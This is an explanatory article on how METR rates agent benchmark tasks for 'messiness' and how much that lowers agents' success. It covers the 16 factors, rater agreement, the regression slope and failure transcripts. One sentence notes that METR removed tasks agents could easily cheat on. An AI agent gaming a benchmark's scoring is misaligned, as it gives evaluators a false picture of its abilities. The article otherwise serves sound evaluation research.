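# Task messiness and how well AI agents do realistic work

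## What does it mean for a task to be messy?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. Researchers mostly measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with written instructions, a prepared computer environment and a program that scores the result. Much paid work lacks some or all of these. The goal may be partly unstated, conditions may change during the work, and it may take an experienced person to judge the result. "Messiness" is a collective name for these properties.

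METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has tried to measure how much messiness affects agents' performance. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated METR's benchmark tasks for messiness on 16 yes-or-no factors. They found that agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but found no evidence that agents were improving more slowly on them. These findings also bear on several well-known forecasts of AI progress that build on METR's measurements.

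### One repair in two versions

A programmer at an online shop could get a clean job or a messy one, and either may come down to changing four lines of code. In the clean version, the programmer receives a small code repository, a note that the sales-tax function rounds some totals wrongly, and a failing test. The job is over when the test passes. In the messy version, a manager writes that the checkout page is slow and asks for a fix. Some customers complain of long waits and others notice nothing. Customers are using the page while the programmer works on it, and the payments team plans to release its own change that afternoon.

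The checkout job has an underspecified goal. Nobody has said whether the page should load in two seconds or half a second, or whether the programmer may remove a fraud check that causes much of the delay. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes this as ordinary in workplaces, where it may be unclear what needs doing, goals may shift during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

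Feedback is also unclear. A programmer who has fixed the tax function can run the test and know within seconds whether the fix works. If the checkout page loads faster on the programmer's own laptop, that is only weak evidence that it will load faster for customers, and load times may fall in the evening because fewer people are shopping. Kwa and colleagues examined records of agents at work and found that all the models they tested often had trouble telling whether a solution was correct when they had no unit tests or answer-checking scripts. Two of the tasks that were hardest for agents, given the tasks' length, required them to guess a hidden function when every probe of it was costly.

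METR calls an environment dynamic if it changes in ways that matter for success "even if the agent takes no actions". The payments team's release would meet that definition because it could undo a good fix or hide a bad one.

Under METR's definition, a task is novel only if it has an unusual constraint or property that accounts for much of the difficulty and "without which the task would be significantly easier or more rote". A job that is merely new to the person doing it doesn't qualify. Suppose an old contract lets the shop open only one connection to its payment provider at a time. The usual fixes for a slow page assume several connections, so the programmer has to find another.

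### Agents, human time and the three task suites

An agent could attempt either version of the repair. In METR's 2025 experiments, a program called a scaffold connected the model to its tools. With the simplest scaffold, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. The agent can use the failing test to check its work in every cycle, but for the checkout page it would have to build its own check.

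METR compares tasks as different as picking out a file and training a model by human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete the task. Most of the measurements come from contractors in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. METR took the geometric mean of only the successful attempts, so one of one hour and another of four hours give a human time of two hours. Leaving out the failures probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, since contractors often failed at more than half of their attempts on them. The researchers had to estimate the time themselves for 21 tasks.

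The 2025 paper drew its 170 tasks mainly from three suites:

- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. A one-minute task might be to look up a fact on Wikipedia. A task of just under an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples.
- RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research tasks, each with a fixed human time of eight hours. One asks for a faster program to fine-tune a model, without any change in what the program does.
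- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single-step tasks of between one and 30 seconds. One asks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote this suite so that it could measure early models such as GPT-2, which could do almost nothing longer.

METR (2026) expanded the suite in January 2026, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks, generally because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring contained errors or agents could easily cheat on them. These repairs are sensible for a benchmark, but they also remove some of the confusion that a worker in an ordinary job would have to deal with.

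### The time horizon

From the agents' successes and failures METR calculates a time horizon, which is the human time of tasks that an agent is estimated to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The calculation rests on one formula:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at the task, t is the task's human time, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. METR knows t from its human measurements and estimates h and β separately for each agent, choosing the values that best fit the agent's record over roughly eight runs per task. METR gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

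Suppose an agent has h = 120 minutes and β = 1, with natural logarithms. On a two-hour task, log h and log t are equal, so p = σ(0) = 50%. On a 30-minute task, log h − log t is log 4, about 1.39, and p is 80%. On an eight-hour task, it is −1.39 and p is 20%. The agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found similar ratios for real agents, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

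They also found that the 50% horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. They trusted this trend more than any single model's horizon, and this caution has come to matter more as agents approach the limits of the task suite. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, ran from five to 66 hours. METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the suite METR used in May 2026.

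A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

The task enters the formula only through t. If contractors needed two hours for the tax bug and two hours for the checkout page, the formula would give an agent the same chance of success at both. But real results differ widely between tasks of similar length. In an example from METR, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes always succeeded at around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length separates these tasks, and messiness is one candidate.

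### What METR's tasks leave out

METR says its tasks differ systematically from real ones. The task suite appendix in the 2025 paper lists five differences: automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents, lax resource constraints, "unpunishing" tasks, and static environments.

In automatic scoring, code running in the task environment determines the final score. According to Kwa and colleagues, this restricts the form a solution can take, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". The decision about the shop's fraud check is one such judgment. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, Ramez Naam describes the same point as a selection effect, in which evaluators who need automatic scoring tend to choose clear-cut tasks. His objection is fair, and METR largely concedes it, but it does not show how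 much the selection changes the results.

No task in the three suites involves interacting with other autonomous agents, whereas the programmer at the shop has to consider the payments team. According to the appendix, cooperation or competition would probably make tasks harder, because the agent would have to predict what others will do and coordinate with them in real time.

Scarce resources seldom matter in METR's tasks. According to the appendix, only a few HCAST tasks and no SWAA tasks require an agent to be noticeably sparing with a limited resource. There is no similar statement in the appendix about RE-Bench, and one RE-Bench task limits the agent to small training runs while it predicts the best settings for a much larger one. At the shop, the scarce resource might be the short period each night when the programmer may restart the payment system.

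A single mistake has serious consequences in very few of METR's tasks. METR contrasts them with chess, where one blunder can greatly reduce the chance of winning. Real work can also be this unforgiving. For example, a bad change to a live checkout page loses orders as soon as it goes out. METR has few such tasks partly because people often fail them, and METR pays for each failed attempt.

Finally, the environments are static, meaning they typically do not change much unless the agent acts on them. An agent can stop, reread the files and find everything as it left it.

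### Length, difficulty and background knowledge

Messiness is easy to confuse with other things that make work hard, especially length, because messier tasks in METR's suite also tend to be longer. One HCAST task asks for a trading simulation to run 30 times faster with all its functions intact. It takes people about eight hours, but a program can check the result, which makes the task less messy. An engineer who has three minutes to decide whether to withdraw a faulty release while orders are failing has a short but messy task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because the work splits easily into independent parts.

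Length is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an agent, even apart from messiness. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty for an agent than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

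Messiness is also different from intellectual difficulty. One RE-Bench task is to write specialised code that computes running totals over a hundred billion inputs on a graphics processor. Few people could do it well, but the goal is clear and the score depends on how fast the code runs. Remote executive assistance requires far less technical skill, but requests keep changing and the work depends on other people's schedules. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that the agents of the time could not do even this work reliably, and suggested that they often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

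Missing context causes the most confusion. METR uses "context" to mean knowledge that experienced employees use in a task but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. Kwa and colleagues tested its effect on a handful of real issues from one of METR's code repositories. One issue was about as clean as real work gets, with an error message showing that a folder did not exist. A maintainer fixed it in five minutes, while an outside contractor took 81. Across the issues compared, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but their results were consistent with the contractors' times. The test covered only three models, all from 2024, so the ratios are rough. Even so, it shows how, if the human time came from an insider, the effect of missing context could be mistaken for an effect of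 messiness. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

The term "messiness" is not always used the same way. The 2025 paper includes poor specification among its examples of messy details, but nine months later, one of its main authors wrote a note for METR that listed low context, clear definition and lack of messiness as separate ways in which benchmarks differ from real work. The paper's broader sense fits the checkout page better, because the vague goal is a large part of what makes that task difficult. Context is best kept separate from messiness because it depends on who does the work. The same page is a different job for its original author than for a newcomer.

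### Level and trend

Messiness could lower agents' performance at any given date, and it could also slow their improvement over time. Slower improvement would affect long-range forecasts much more. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, halving an agent's time horizon delays the date when agents can do month-long tasks by about seven months, while doubling the time the horizon takes to double delays it by almost five years.

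AI may be improving more slowly on messy work. AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Those rewards are easy to give when a program can check the answer, which is easy in programming and mathematics. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in those two fields. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

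In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some were for judgment tasks, where an expert must assess the work because no clear, fast feedback shows whether it was done well. In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models of late 2026 did poorly on this task, but results from one date cannot show whether models are catching up on such work, or how quickly.

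How much worse do agents do on messy tasks than on clean tasks of the same length at the same date (the level gap)? And do agents improve at different rates on messy and clean tasks (the trend gap)?

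## How does METR rate tasks for messiness?

METR marked each of the 16 messiness factors as present or absent in every HCAST and RE-Bench task. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present, from 0 to 16. METR left out the very short SWAA tasks, so the scores cover 104 of the 170 tasks in the 2025 paper.

METR chose factors that it expected to be both representative of how real tasks are systematically harder than benchmark tasks and relevant to how well agents perform. For example, ugly formatting is typical of office documents, but it would not be relevant if agents read ugly documents as easily as tidy ones. An agent might fail a puzzle about the letters in a word, but such a puzzle would not be representative because few jobs include them.

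The messiness criteria cover only things that make real tasks harder. Features that make real work easier, such as colleagues who answer questions and old projects to copy from, don't lower the score. A task with a high score has many of the difficulties METR expected, but it may not be harder overall.

### The 16 factors

One factor is *real life source*, which METR marks as present if a task represents a complete real-world job or comes from an actual problem, provided nobody has deliberately cut it down to an easier part. A bug report from a company's own software would count.

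Seven factors concern the environment the agent works in. Some of the examples in the tables below come from METR's definitions, and the others are illustrations.

| Factor | When METR marks it as present | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resource limited | The agent has a one-time resource that is hard to replenish, and using it wisely matters more than the usual limits on time and cost | The agent may query an answer checker only ten times |
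| Not easily resettable | The agent would find it hard to return to the starting state, even if it had done nothing obviously foolish | An assistant has already emailed the invitations |
| Irreversible mistake availability | There is a more than 20% chance that a person at the 20th percentile of those with the right background would permanently lower the achievable score during the first half of the work | A chemist uses up the only sample on the wrong test |
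| Dynamic environment | For a significant part of the task, conditions that matter for success change even if the agent does nothing | Share prices move while an agent is trading |
| Difficult counterfactuals | In important parts of the task, it is hard to tell whether the agent or something else caused an effect | A computer network slows down now and then, with or without the agent's changes |
| Is suboptimal behavior exploited | The agent competes with agents or programs that take advantage of its weaknesses | A poker program bluffs more against a player who folds too often |
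| Real-time coordination | The agent must coordinate with others in real time or manage several live processes at once | An engineer runs four training jobs in parallel |

Some ratings depend on details in the definitions. Monitoring a single training run does not count as real-time coordination, but running several in parallel does if the task requires it. An opponent may be a simple program. METR's 2025 suite has no other autonomous agents, but five of its tasks involve writing code to withstand an adversary, so METR could mark exploited behaviour as present.

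Another four factors concern how someone judges success, and how much the agent knows about this in advance.

| Factor | When METR marks it as present | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not purely automatic scoring | A program alone does not determine the score | An editor reads the article and grades it |
| Implicit generalizability required | An answer could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for its evident purpose, and the scoring checks for this | A small language model is accurate enough but takes a minute to produce each piece of a word |
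| Non explicit scoring description | The agent lacks information about the scoring, and this leaves it unsure what to do | A client wants a program to be fast and accurate but does not mention which matters more |
| No provided verification mechanisms | The task offers no way to check an answer along the way, so checking takes real effort | A translator has no reference translation |

Missing information about the scoring does not always count toward a task's messiness. METR gives the example of a task that asks for the number of days in March 2022. The request is clear without an explanation of the scoring.

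The printed definition of *not purely automatic scoring* is muddled because two of its three conditions describe fully automatic scoring: the scoring program always returns a result, and it checks every rule in the instructions. The raters presumably relied on the factor's name rather than this definition.

The last four factors concern what the agent must find out or change.

| Factor | When METR marks it as present | Example |
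|---|---|---|
| Information seeking required | The agent must gather information that nobody would expect it to know beforehand | A tester probes a device that has no manual |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property accounts for much of the difficulty | A programmer must build a calculator without typing any digits |
| Self modification required | The agent must change part of itself or the code through which it acts, build itself a new tool, or produce data for such changes | An agent must write its own image viewer before it can read a chart |
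| Self improvement required | The agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks | An agent produces training data that improves its work as an agent in general |

Few jobs require self-modification or self-improvement, so most office work can score at most 14 in practice. The two items are odd ones to include on a list of what makes ordinary work hard, but they fit METR's interest in whether AI systems could take over AI research.

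### Raters and scores

Two contractors working inside METR and one researcher rated the tasks for messiness. METR does not say whether all three rated every task or how they settled disagreements. Megan Kinniment, who ran the messiness experiments, also oversaw the creation of many HCAST tasks, so at least one person on the project knew those tasks well.

The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details, but does not break this estimate down by factor. Very few short tasks have high scores, which limits any comparison of clean and messy tasks of the same length.

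The messiness scores are likely low partly because messy tasks cost more to build and run. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) describes trade-offs between realism, variety, the cost of building a task and the ease of running it. Simulating a changing environment takes work, and an expert who judges the results has to judge every run. METR also mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but may be able to do within one or two years, and it warns that this could introduce selection bias.

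METR's "messy" tasks are therefore messy only by the standards of a fairly clean suite. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the messier half of the tasks the most realistic half and argues that agents' low success rates on it should have been METR's main result. METR gave him some grounds for this, since it presents the messiness factors as ways its tasks differ from hard real-world tasks. But even the messiest task in the suite scores lower for messiness than METR's estimate for a research paper.

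Messiness is also a poor measure of realism. The hidden-function puzzles in METR's suite, where each probe uses up a budget, could plausibly score four or five points for factors such as limited resources, irreversible mistakes and information seeking, although hardly anyone does such puzzles for a living. The missing-folder repair in METR's own code was real work, but it might score only one or two. Only *real life source* measures realism directly, and it is worth one of the 16 points.

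### A worked example

One HCAST task to score is writing a data-conversion script, for which the agent has to work out the rules from example files. An ordinary office project to compare it with might be arranging a two-day staff conference for 60 people on a fixed budget and dealing with any problems on the day.

The marks below are illustrative and are not METR's own. They are based on METR's definitions and its one-sentence description of the data task, so METR's raters may have marked the task differently.

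| Factor | Data conversion | Staff conference |
|---|---|---|
| Real life source | Yes: companies pay for such scripts | Yes: it is an actual job |
| Resource limited | No | Yes: the budget is fixed and deposits are non-refundable |
| Not easily resettable | No: the agent can delete the script and start again | Yes: the organiser cannot take back signed contracts |
| Irreversible mistake availability | No | Doubtful: a weak organiser might pay a deposit for the wrong dates |
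| Dynamic environment | No | Yes: venues fill up and speakers cancel |
| Difficult counterfactuals | No | Doubtful: low sign-ups could be due to the date or to the invitation |
| Is suboptimal behavior exploited | No | Doubtful: a venue may charge a careless buyer more |
| Real-time coordination | No | Yes: caterers and technicians need directions on the day |
| Not purely automatic scoring | No | Yes: staff and managers judge the result |
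| Implicit generalizability required | Doubtful: a script could fit the examples but fail on new files | Yes: a cheap venue far from any station meets the budget but suits nobody |
| Non explicit scoring description | No: the converted data are right or wrong | Yes: nobody has weighed cost against comfort |
| No provided verification mechanisms | Doubtful: the examples test only known cases | Yes: there is no test to run before the event |
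| Information seeking required | Doubtful: the rules are unknown, but the files contain them | Yes: the organiser must ask about diets and travel |
| Novel situation | Doubtful: the missing rules make the job less rote, but this is not very unusual | No: companies hold conferences all the time |
| Self modification required | No | No |
| Self improvement required | No | No |

The data conversion has one clear "yes" and four doubtful answers, so it could score from 1 to 5. The staff conference has ten clear "yes" answers and three doubtful ones, so it could score from 10 to 13. That is higher than the score of any task in METR's suite and within METR's range for a research paper, although organising a conference takes no scientific insight.

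The two scores would remain far apart however the doubtful judgments were settled. But those judgments could move the data conversion from well below METR's average of 3.2 to well above it. The scale can separate very different tasks, but it is much less dependable between 0 and 8, where all of METR's tasks lie.

A task's messiness rating depends heavily on how broadly the rater interprets a definition. If reading the example files counts as information seeking, so does reading the code before fixing a bug, and nearly every task in the suite would get the point. METR's own example of probing an unfamiliar system supports a narrower interpretation, under which only a minority of tasks would get it.

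### Adding up the marks

Each factor adds one point, so a task gets the same increase for requiring an agent to permanently improve itself as for having no answer checker. A score of 3 can come from 560 different combinations of the 16 factors (16 × 15 × 14 ÷ 6), and two tasks with this score may have no factor in common.

Equal weights avoid two problems, however. METR could not have reliably estimated 16 separate weights from only 104 tasks, and fitting the weights to the agents' results would have built a link between messiness and failure into the score.

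A bigger concern is that some factors may not make tasks harder. On the benchmark in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), agents scored an average of 10.4 points higher on tasks built from real-world records than on tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. The two groups contain different jobs, so the difference may have little to do with their source. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a real-life source deserves a point for difficulty.

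Yes-or-no marks also don't capture differences of degree. METR modified an HCAST task in which the agent searches folders for a particular fact. The modified version has random numbers for folder names, meaningless file names such as "final", and a question that no longer names the report containing the answer. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes. Yet the messiness score would probably stay the same, because both versions require the agent to look for information and no other factor clearly changes.

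The model o1 succeeded in 50% of runs on the scrambled version, compared with 34% on the original. In the original, it often searched for the exact words "AR report", failed to find them because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. In the scrambled version, it had no name to search for, so it looked through the files more broadly. METR did about a hundred runs across the two versions. If it divided them evenly, the difference has a standard error of about 10 percentage points and could be due to chance. METR concludes only that it is hard to predict how a given change to a task will affect agents.

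Several factors overlap, so a single feature can earn more than one point. For example, METR lists a permanent count of guesses that lowers the agent's score as a limited resource. The agent also cannot reset the count or undo a wasted early guess, so the count could add three points. Non-refundable deposits have a similar effect in the conference example. An agent that must improve itself will usually have to modify itself too. METR could show how serious the overlap is by publishing how often each pair of factors occurs together.

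A task gets a point for *implicit generalizability required* only if its scoring checks whether an answer serves its purpose. The same work would rate one point lower for messiness if the scoring did not include that check.

### Expectations and agreement

The raters may have known which tasks agents had failed, which could have made them quicker to call those tasks novel or to imagine irreversible mistakes in them. METR reports that it wrote all the SWAA tasks before seeing any AI attempts at them, but it mentions no similar precaution for the messiness labels. The risk of bias is greater for factors that require more judgment. For example, a rater has to imagine what a person at the 20th percentile would get wrong, but can look up whether a task comes with a way to check answers.

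METR acknowledges a related problem: its factors were "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". It chose properties that seemed relevant to performance and that it expected to make tasks harder. METR warns that this may make messiness look more harmful than it is, and that adjustments based on the score may work less well for models released long before or after the analysis. This addresses the objection about selection, but not bias in the marks themselves.

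METR doesn't report how often its messiness raters agreed. Elsewhere in the same paper, it reports agreement between people who graded solutions to real issues from one of its code repositories. The correlation was 88% to 91% between maintainers' grades, but only 50% to 60% between contractors' grades. Two of the three messiness raters were contractors. They were doing a different job and may have known the tasks better, so the lower figure may not apply to them, but it shows that METR could not assume its raters would agree.

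A simple percentage of matching marks would make agreement look better than it is. An average score of 3.2 out of 16 means that 20% of the marks are "present". Two raters who each marked 20% of the factors at random would agree 68% of the time, because 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If METR's raters had agreed on 84% of the marks, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, which is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

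Because the score adds up 16 marks, even occasional errors would matter. Suppose a task has three of the factors and a rater gets one mark in ten wrong. On average, the rater would miss 0.3 of the factors present and wrongly add 1.3 others, giving a score of 4. Individual scores would typically differ from that average by about 1.2 points. Errors of this size are large when no task scores above 8.

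Random errors in the ratings tend to hide a real link between messiness and success, while raters' expectations tend to exaggerate it. Ratings from people who had not seen the agents' results, along with a measure of how closely raters agreed, would help to show which effect is larger. However, METR designed this analysis and its other supplementary experiments to detect large differences. A rough count is enough to separate data conversion from a staff conference, but a weak basis for comparing a task that scores 3 with one that scores 4.

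### Other rating schemes

More detailed ratings do not automatically solve these problems. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an online post about why agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than others, describes a second attempt to rate the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The model GPT-5.4, placed inside each task environment, graded around 25 factors, most of them yes-or-no. METR has one factor for whether a task offers a way to check an answer, while the post has five that distinguish, for example, an exact score from a reasonable approximation. GPT-5.4 also had to explain each mark and rate its confidence in it from 1 to 10.

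The post compares each factor separately with agents' results, rather than adding the factors up, and finds little relationship. It lists several possible reasons, including imperfect definitions, yes-or-no marks that oversimplify, and limited spot checks of the model's grading. Some factors were too vague to check, and the author did not always understand a task well enough to judge it confidently. METR's human raters could easily have had the same trouble.

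METR's list also has gaps. For example, no factor covers permission, though the organiser of the staff conference might need a director to approve the deposit. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, call a difficulty organisational when an agent has to get the goal, the information or the authority to act from elsewhere in an organisation. In one example, two companies have merged, and a human resources employee must work out when some colleagues' service officially began. The calculation may be trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, and some of these sources may conflict.

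Barres and colleagues describe organisational work along six dimensions: interdependence between tasks, information, authority, timing, incentives, and change in the environment. METR's *dynamic environment* factor closely matches the sixth dimension. *Real-time coordination* covers part of timing, and *is suboptimal behavior exploited* covers part of incentives, although it concerns opponents rather than colleagues with different priorities.

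Barres and colleagues reject adding these dimensions up, because they are not "points that can be scored on a single scale". For example, ten people who work independently may cause fewer problems than two who constantly need each other's results. The objection also applies to METR's score, although METR wanted a single number so that it could sort its tasks into a cleaner and a messier group.

METR's gaps are common among benchmarks. Barres and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to label the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks, and required a quotation from the paper for every positive label. Only 118 of the benchmarks (23%) were reported to include any of the six dimensions, though the share grew from one of 49 published before 2023 to 42 of 129 published in 2026. Of the 66 that included the information dimension, only four relied on knowledge held by colleagues. The labels are based on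 what the papers report, so they may miss conditions that the tasks include but the papers don't mention.

Irrelevant and outdated material also makes tasks messier, but METR has no separate factor for it. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on agent benchmark design, separates structural difficulty from interaction difficulty. Structural difficulty depends on the steps in a correct solution, such as how many there are and whether they change anything or only read data. Interaction difficulty comes from ambiguous instructions, distractors, stale information and the user's behaviour.

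*WorkWorlds* (2026) tested the effect of surrounding material by giving agents the same eight tasks in a full company environment and in an environment built for each task. Agents did better in the task-specific environments on seven of the eight tasks. They failed 175 checks in the full company because they never reached the relevant evidence, compared with 63 in the task-specific environments. METR would probably mark *information seeking required* as present in both environments. The pass rate also depended on which expert built the environment, changing by an average of 6.6 percentage points when one expert's version of a task was exchanged for another's.

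Raters can also score realism separately from difficulty. For *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark of the values that agents act on, human experts rated how realistic the tasks and environments were on a graded scale. Environments averaged 4.50 and tasks 4.23, and *Agent-ValueBench* also reports the spread of the ratings. Rating METR's tasks this way could show whether the messier ones are more realistic, which the messiness score cannot show.

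Changing one condition and keeping the rest of the task the same makes it easier to isolate the effect of a single kind of mess. Barres and colleagues recommend doing this for organisational conditions while keeping the technical task roughly constant. METR's file-name experiment came close to this design, but it covered only one task and also changed the wording of the question.

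## How much worse do agents do on messier tasks?

In METR's data, agents' average success rate is about eight percentage points lower for each additional messiness factor, after controlling for task length. Kwa and colleagues estimated this from the HCAST tasks, which are mostly fairly clean, and from models released by spring 2025. They don't list the models included in the average, but success rates in their HCAST results range from 0% for GPT-3 to 65% for o3, with the original GPT-4 at 23%.

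### From task length to the messiness slope

METR first predicts how often an agent should succeed at each task, based on how long the task takes humans and the agent's time horizon. It then subtracts that prediction from the agent's actual success rate, plots the differences against the tasks' messiness scores, and fits a straight line.

For the same agent, with a 50% horizon of two hours, the time-horizon formula gives an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task and 20% on an eight-hour task. If it succeeds in four of eight runs on the short task, the remainder is 50 − 80 = −30 percentage points. If it succeeds in three of eight runs on the long task, the remainder is 37.5 − 20 = +17.5 points. If the short task is messy and the long one is clean, both results suggest that messiness hurts, even though the agent did better on the short task.

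The fitted line has a slope of b = −0.081. If two tasks are the same length and one scores a point higher on messiness, agents' average success rate should be about 8.1 percentage points lower on the messier task.

The line has an R² of 0.251 (a correlation of about −0.5), so messiness scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the remainders. The rest must come from other sources, such as luck in individual runs, errors in the human times, or difficulties that the 16 factors don't cover. Kwa and colleagues also found an average correlation of 0.38 between different models' remainders, so a task that is unexpectedly hard for one model tends to be unexpectedly hard for others.

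The paper defines "excess success rate" in two ways. The caption of the messiness plot defines it as actual success minus predicted success, but other passages divide this difference by the prediction. Under the second definition, one messiness point would lower success by 8.1% of the predicted rate, or only about four percentage points when the prediction is 50%. The simple difference is the more natural reading here because it comes from the plot's own caption.

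METR gives no margin of error for the slope, but R² and the number of tasks (n) imply one:

standard error = |b| × √((1/R² − 1) / (n − 2))

With 97 independent tasks, the standard error is about 0.014, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 11 percentage points per messiness factor. But HCAST tasks come in families of similar tasks, and Witkin counts 46 families in METR's 2025 suite. If each family counts as one observation, the interval widens to between 4 and 12 points. The size of the effect is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

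### Comparing messiness with length

A reader commenting on *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique of how people use METR's results, reported using Claude to repeat METR's comparison of success with human time. On HCAST alone, average success fell by 7.7 percentage points with each doubling of human time. That is about the same as the drop for each additional messiness factor. A one-hour task with three extra factors would be roughly as hard for agents as an eight-hour task of ordinary messiness.

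In the same calculation, task length accounted for 48% of the variation in success on HCAST, compared with 83% when METR included the very short SWAA tasks. If messiness explains a quarter of the remaining 52%, length and messiness together explain about 61%. That figure is approximate because the two calculations fit different curves.

METR's slope may also understate the effect of messiness. Messy conditions slow people down too, and the regression treats the extra time as task length. In METR's file-name experiment, for example, scrambling the folders more than doubled the human time. The regression would therefore predict a lower success rate for the scrambled version even if both versions had the same messiness score. Letting a clean job become messy may reduce an agent's chance of success in two ways, by making the job longer and by making it harder than other jobs of its new length.

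Fitting length first, as METR does, also shrinks the messiness slope, because it attributes to length any effect that the two share. If the correlation between messiness and the logarithm of human time were 0.5, the two-step slope would be 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the slope from a regression that fits both together, and METR's −0.081 would become about −0.108 in the joint regression. METR shows in a plot that messiness and length are related but doesn't give the correlation, so the size of this correction is unknown.

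### Extending the line to real projects

At 8.1 percentage points per point of messiness, going from the average score of 3.2 to the maximum of 8 lowers the success rate by about 39 percentage points. If the same trend held for a research paper, which METR estimates would score 9 to 15, the success rate would be 47 to 96 points lower than at the average score.

The table below applies the line to a task whose length predicts a 50% success rate. It assumes that agents do as well as length predicts on tasks of average messiness. The last column replaces the straight line with a curve on which each additional messiness factor multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 0.72. For the first factor added, starting from 50%, the curve gives the same result as METR's slope.

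| Messiness score | Success on the straight line | Success on the odds curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 74% |
| 3.2 (average) | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 35% | 36% |
| 8 (METR's messiest task) | 11% | 17% |
| 9 (low estimate for a research paper) | 3% | 13% |
| 15 (high estimate for a research paper) | −46% | 2% |

The two columns are close up to a score of 5 and then move apart. At 15, the straight line gives a success rate below zero, which is impossible. For a task whose length predicts only 20% success, the line reaches zero even at a score of 5.7, well within the range of METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues say in a footnote that they used a linear approximation only to give a rough, intuitive sense of the effect's size.

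The odds curve avoids impossible values, but no data support it above a score of 8 either. It might be too pessimistic there, because a ninth factor may add little once a task already has eight, or too optimistic, because difficulties can compound, as when a changing environment makes it harder to learn from weak feedback. METR's regression gives good reason to expect that agents would do worse on a research project than on a clean task of the same length, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much worse.

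### What agents did in messy conditions

Transcripts of agents' runs give some idea of why they do worse on messier tasks. METR labelled the causes of failure in 31 randomly chosen failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) and 32 by its o1 (December 2024).

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
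| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The older model often got stuck in loops, which o1 rarely did. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, which METR defines to include submitting a solution without checking it. METR notes that agents often submitted before looking at all the code or information they needed. These habits matter most when a task offers no easy check and the agent has to look for information. But METR did not sort the failures by messiness, and it notes that o1's failures came from harder tasks because o1 had solved more of the easy ones. With only about 30 runs per model, the rise in early abandonment from 8 to 16 could also be partly luck.

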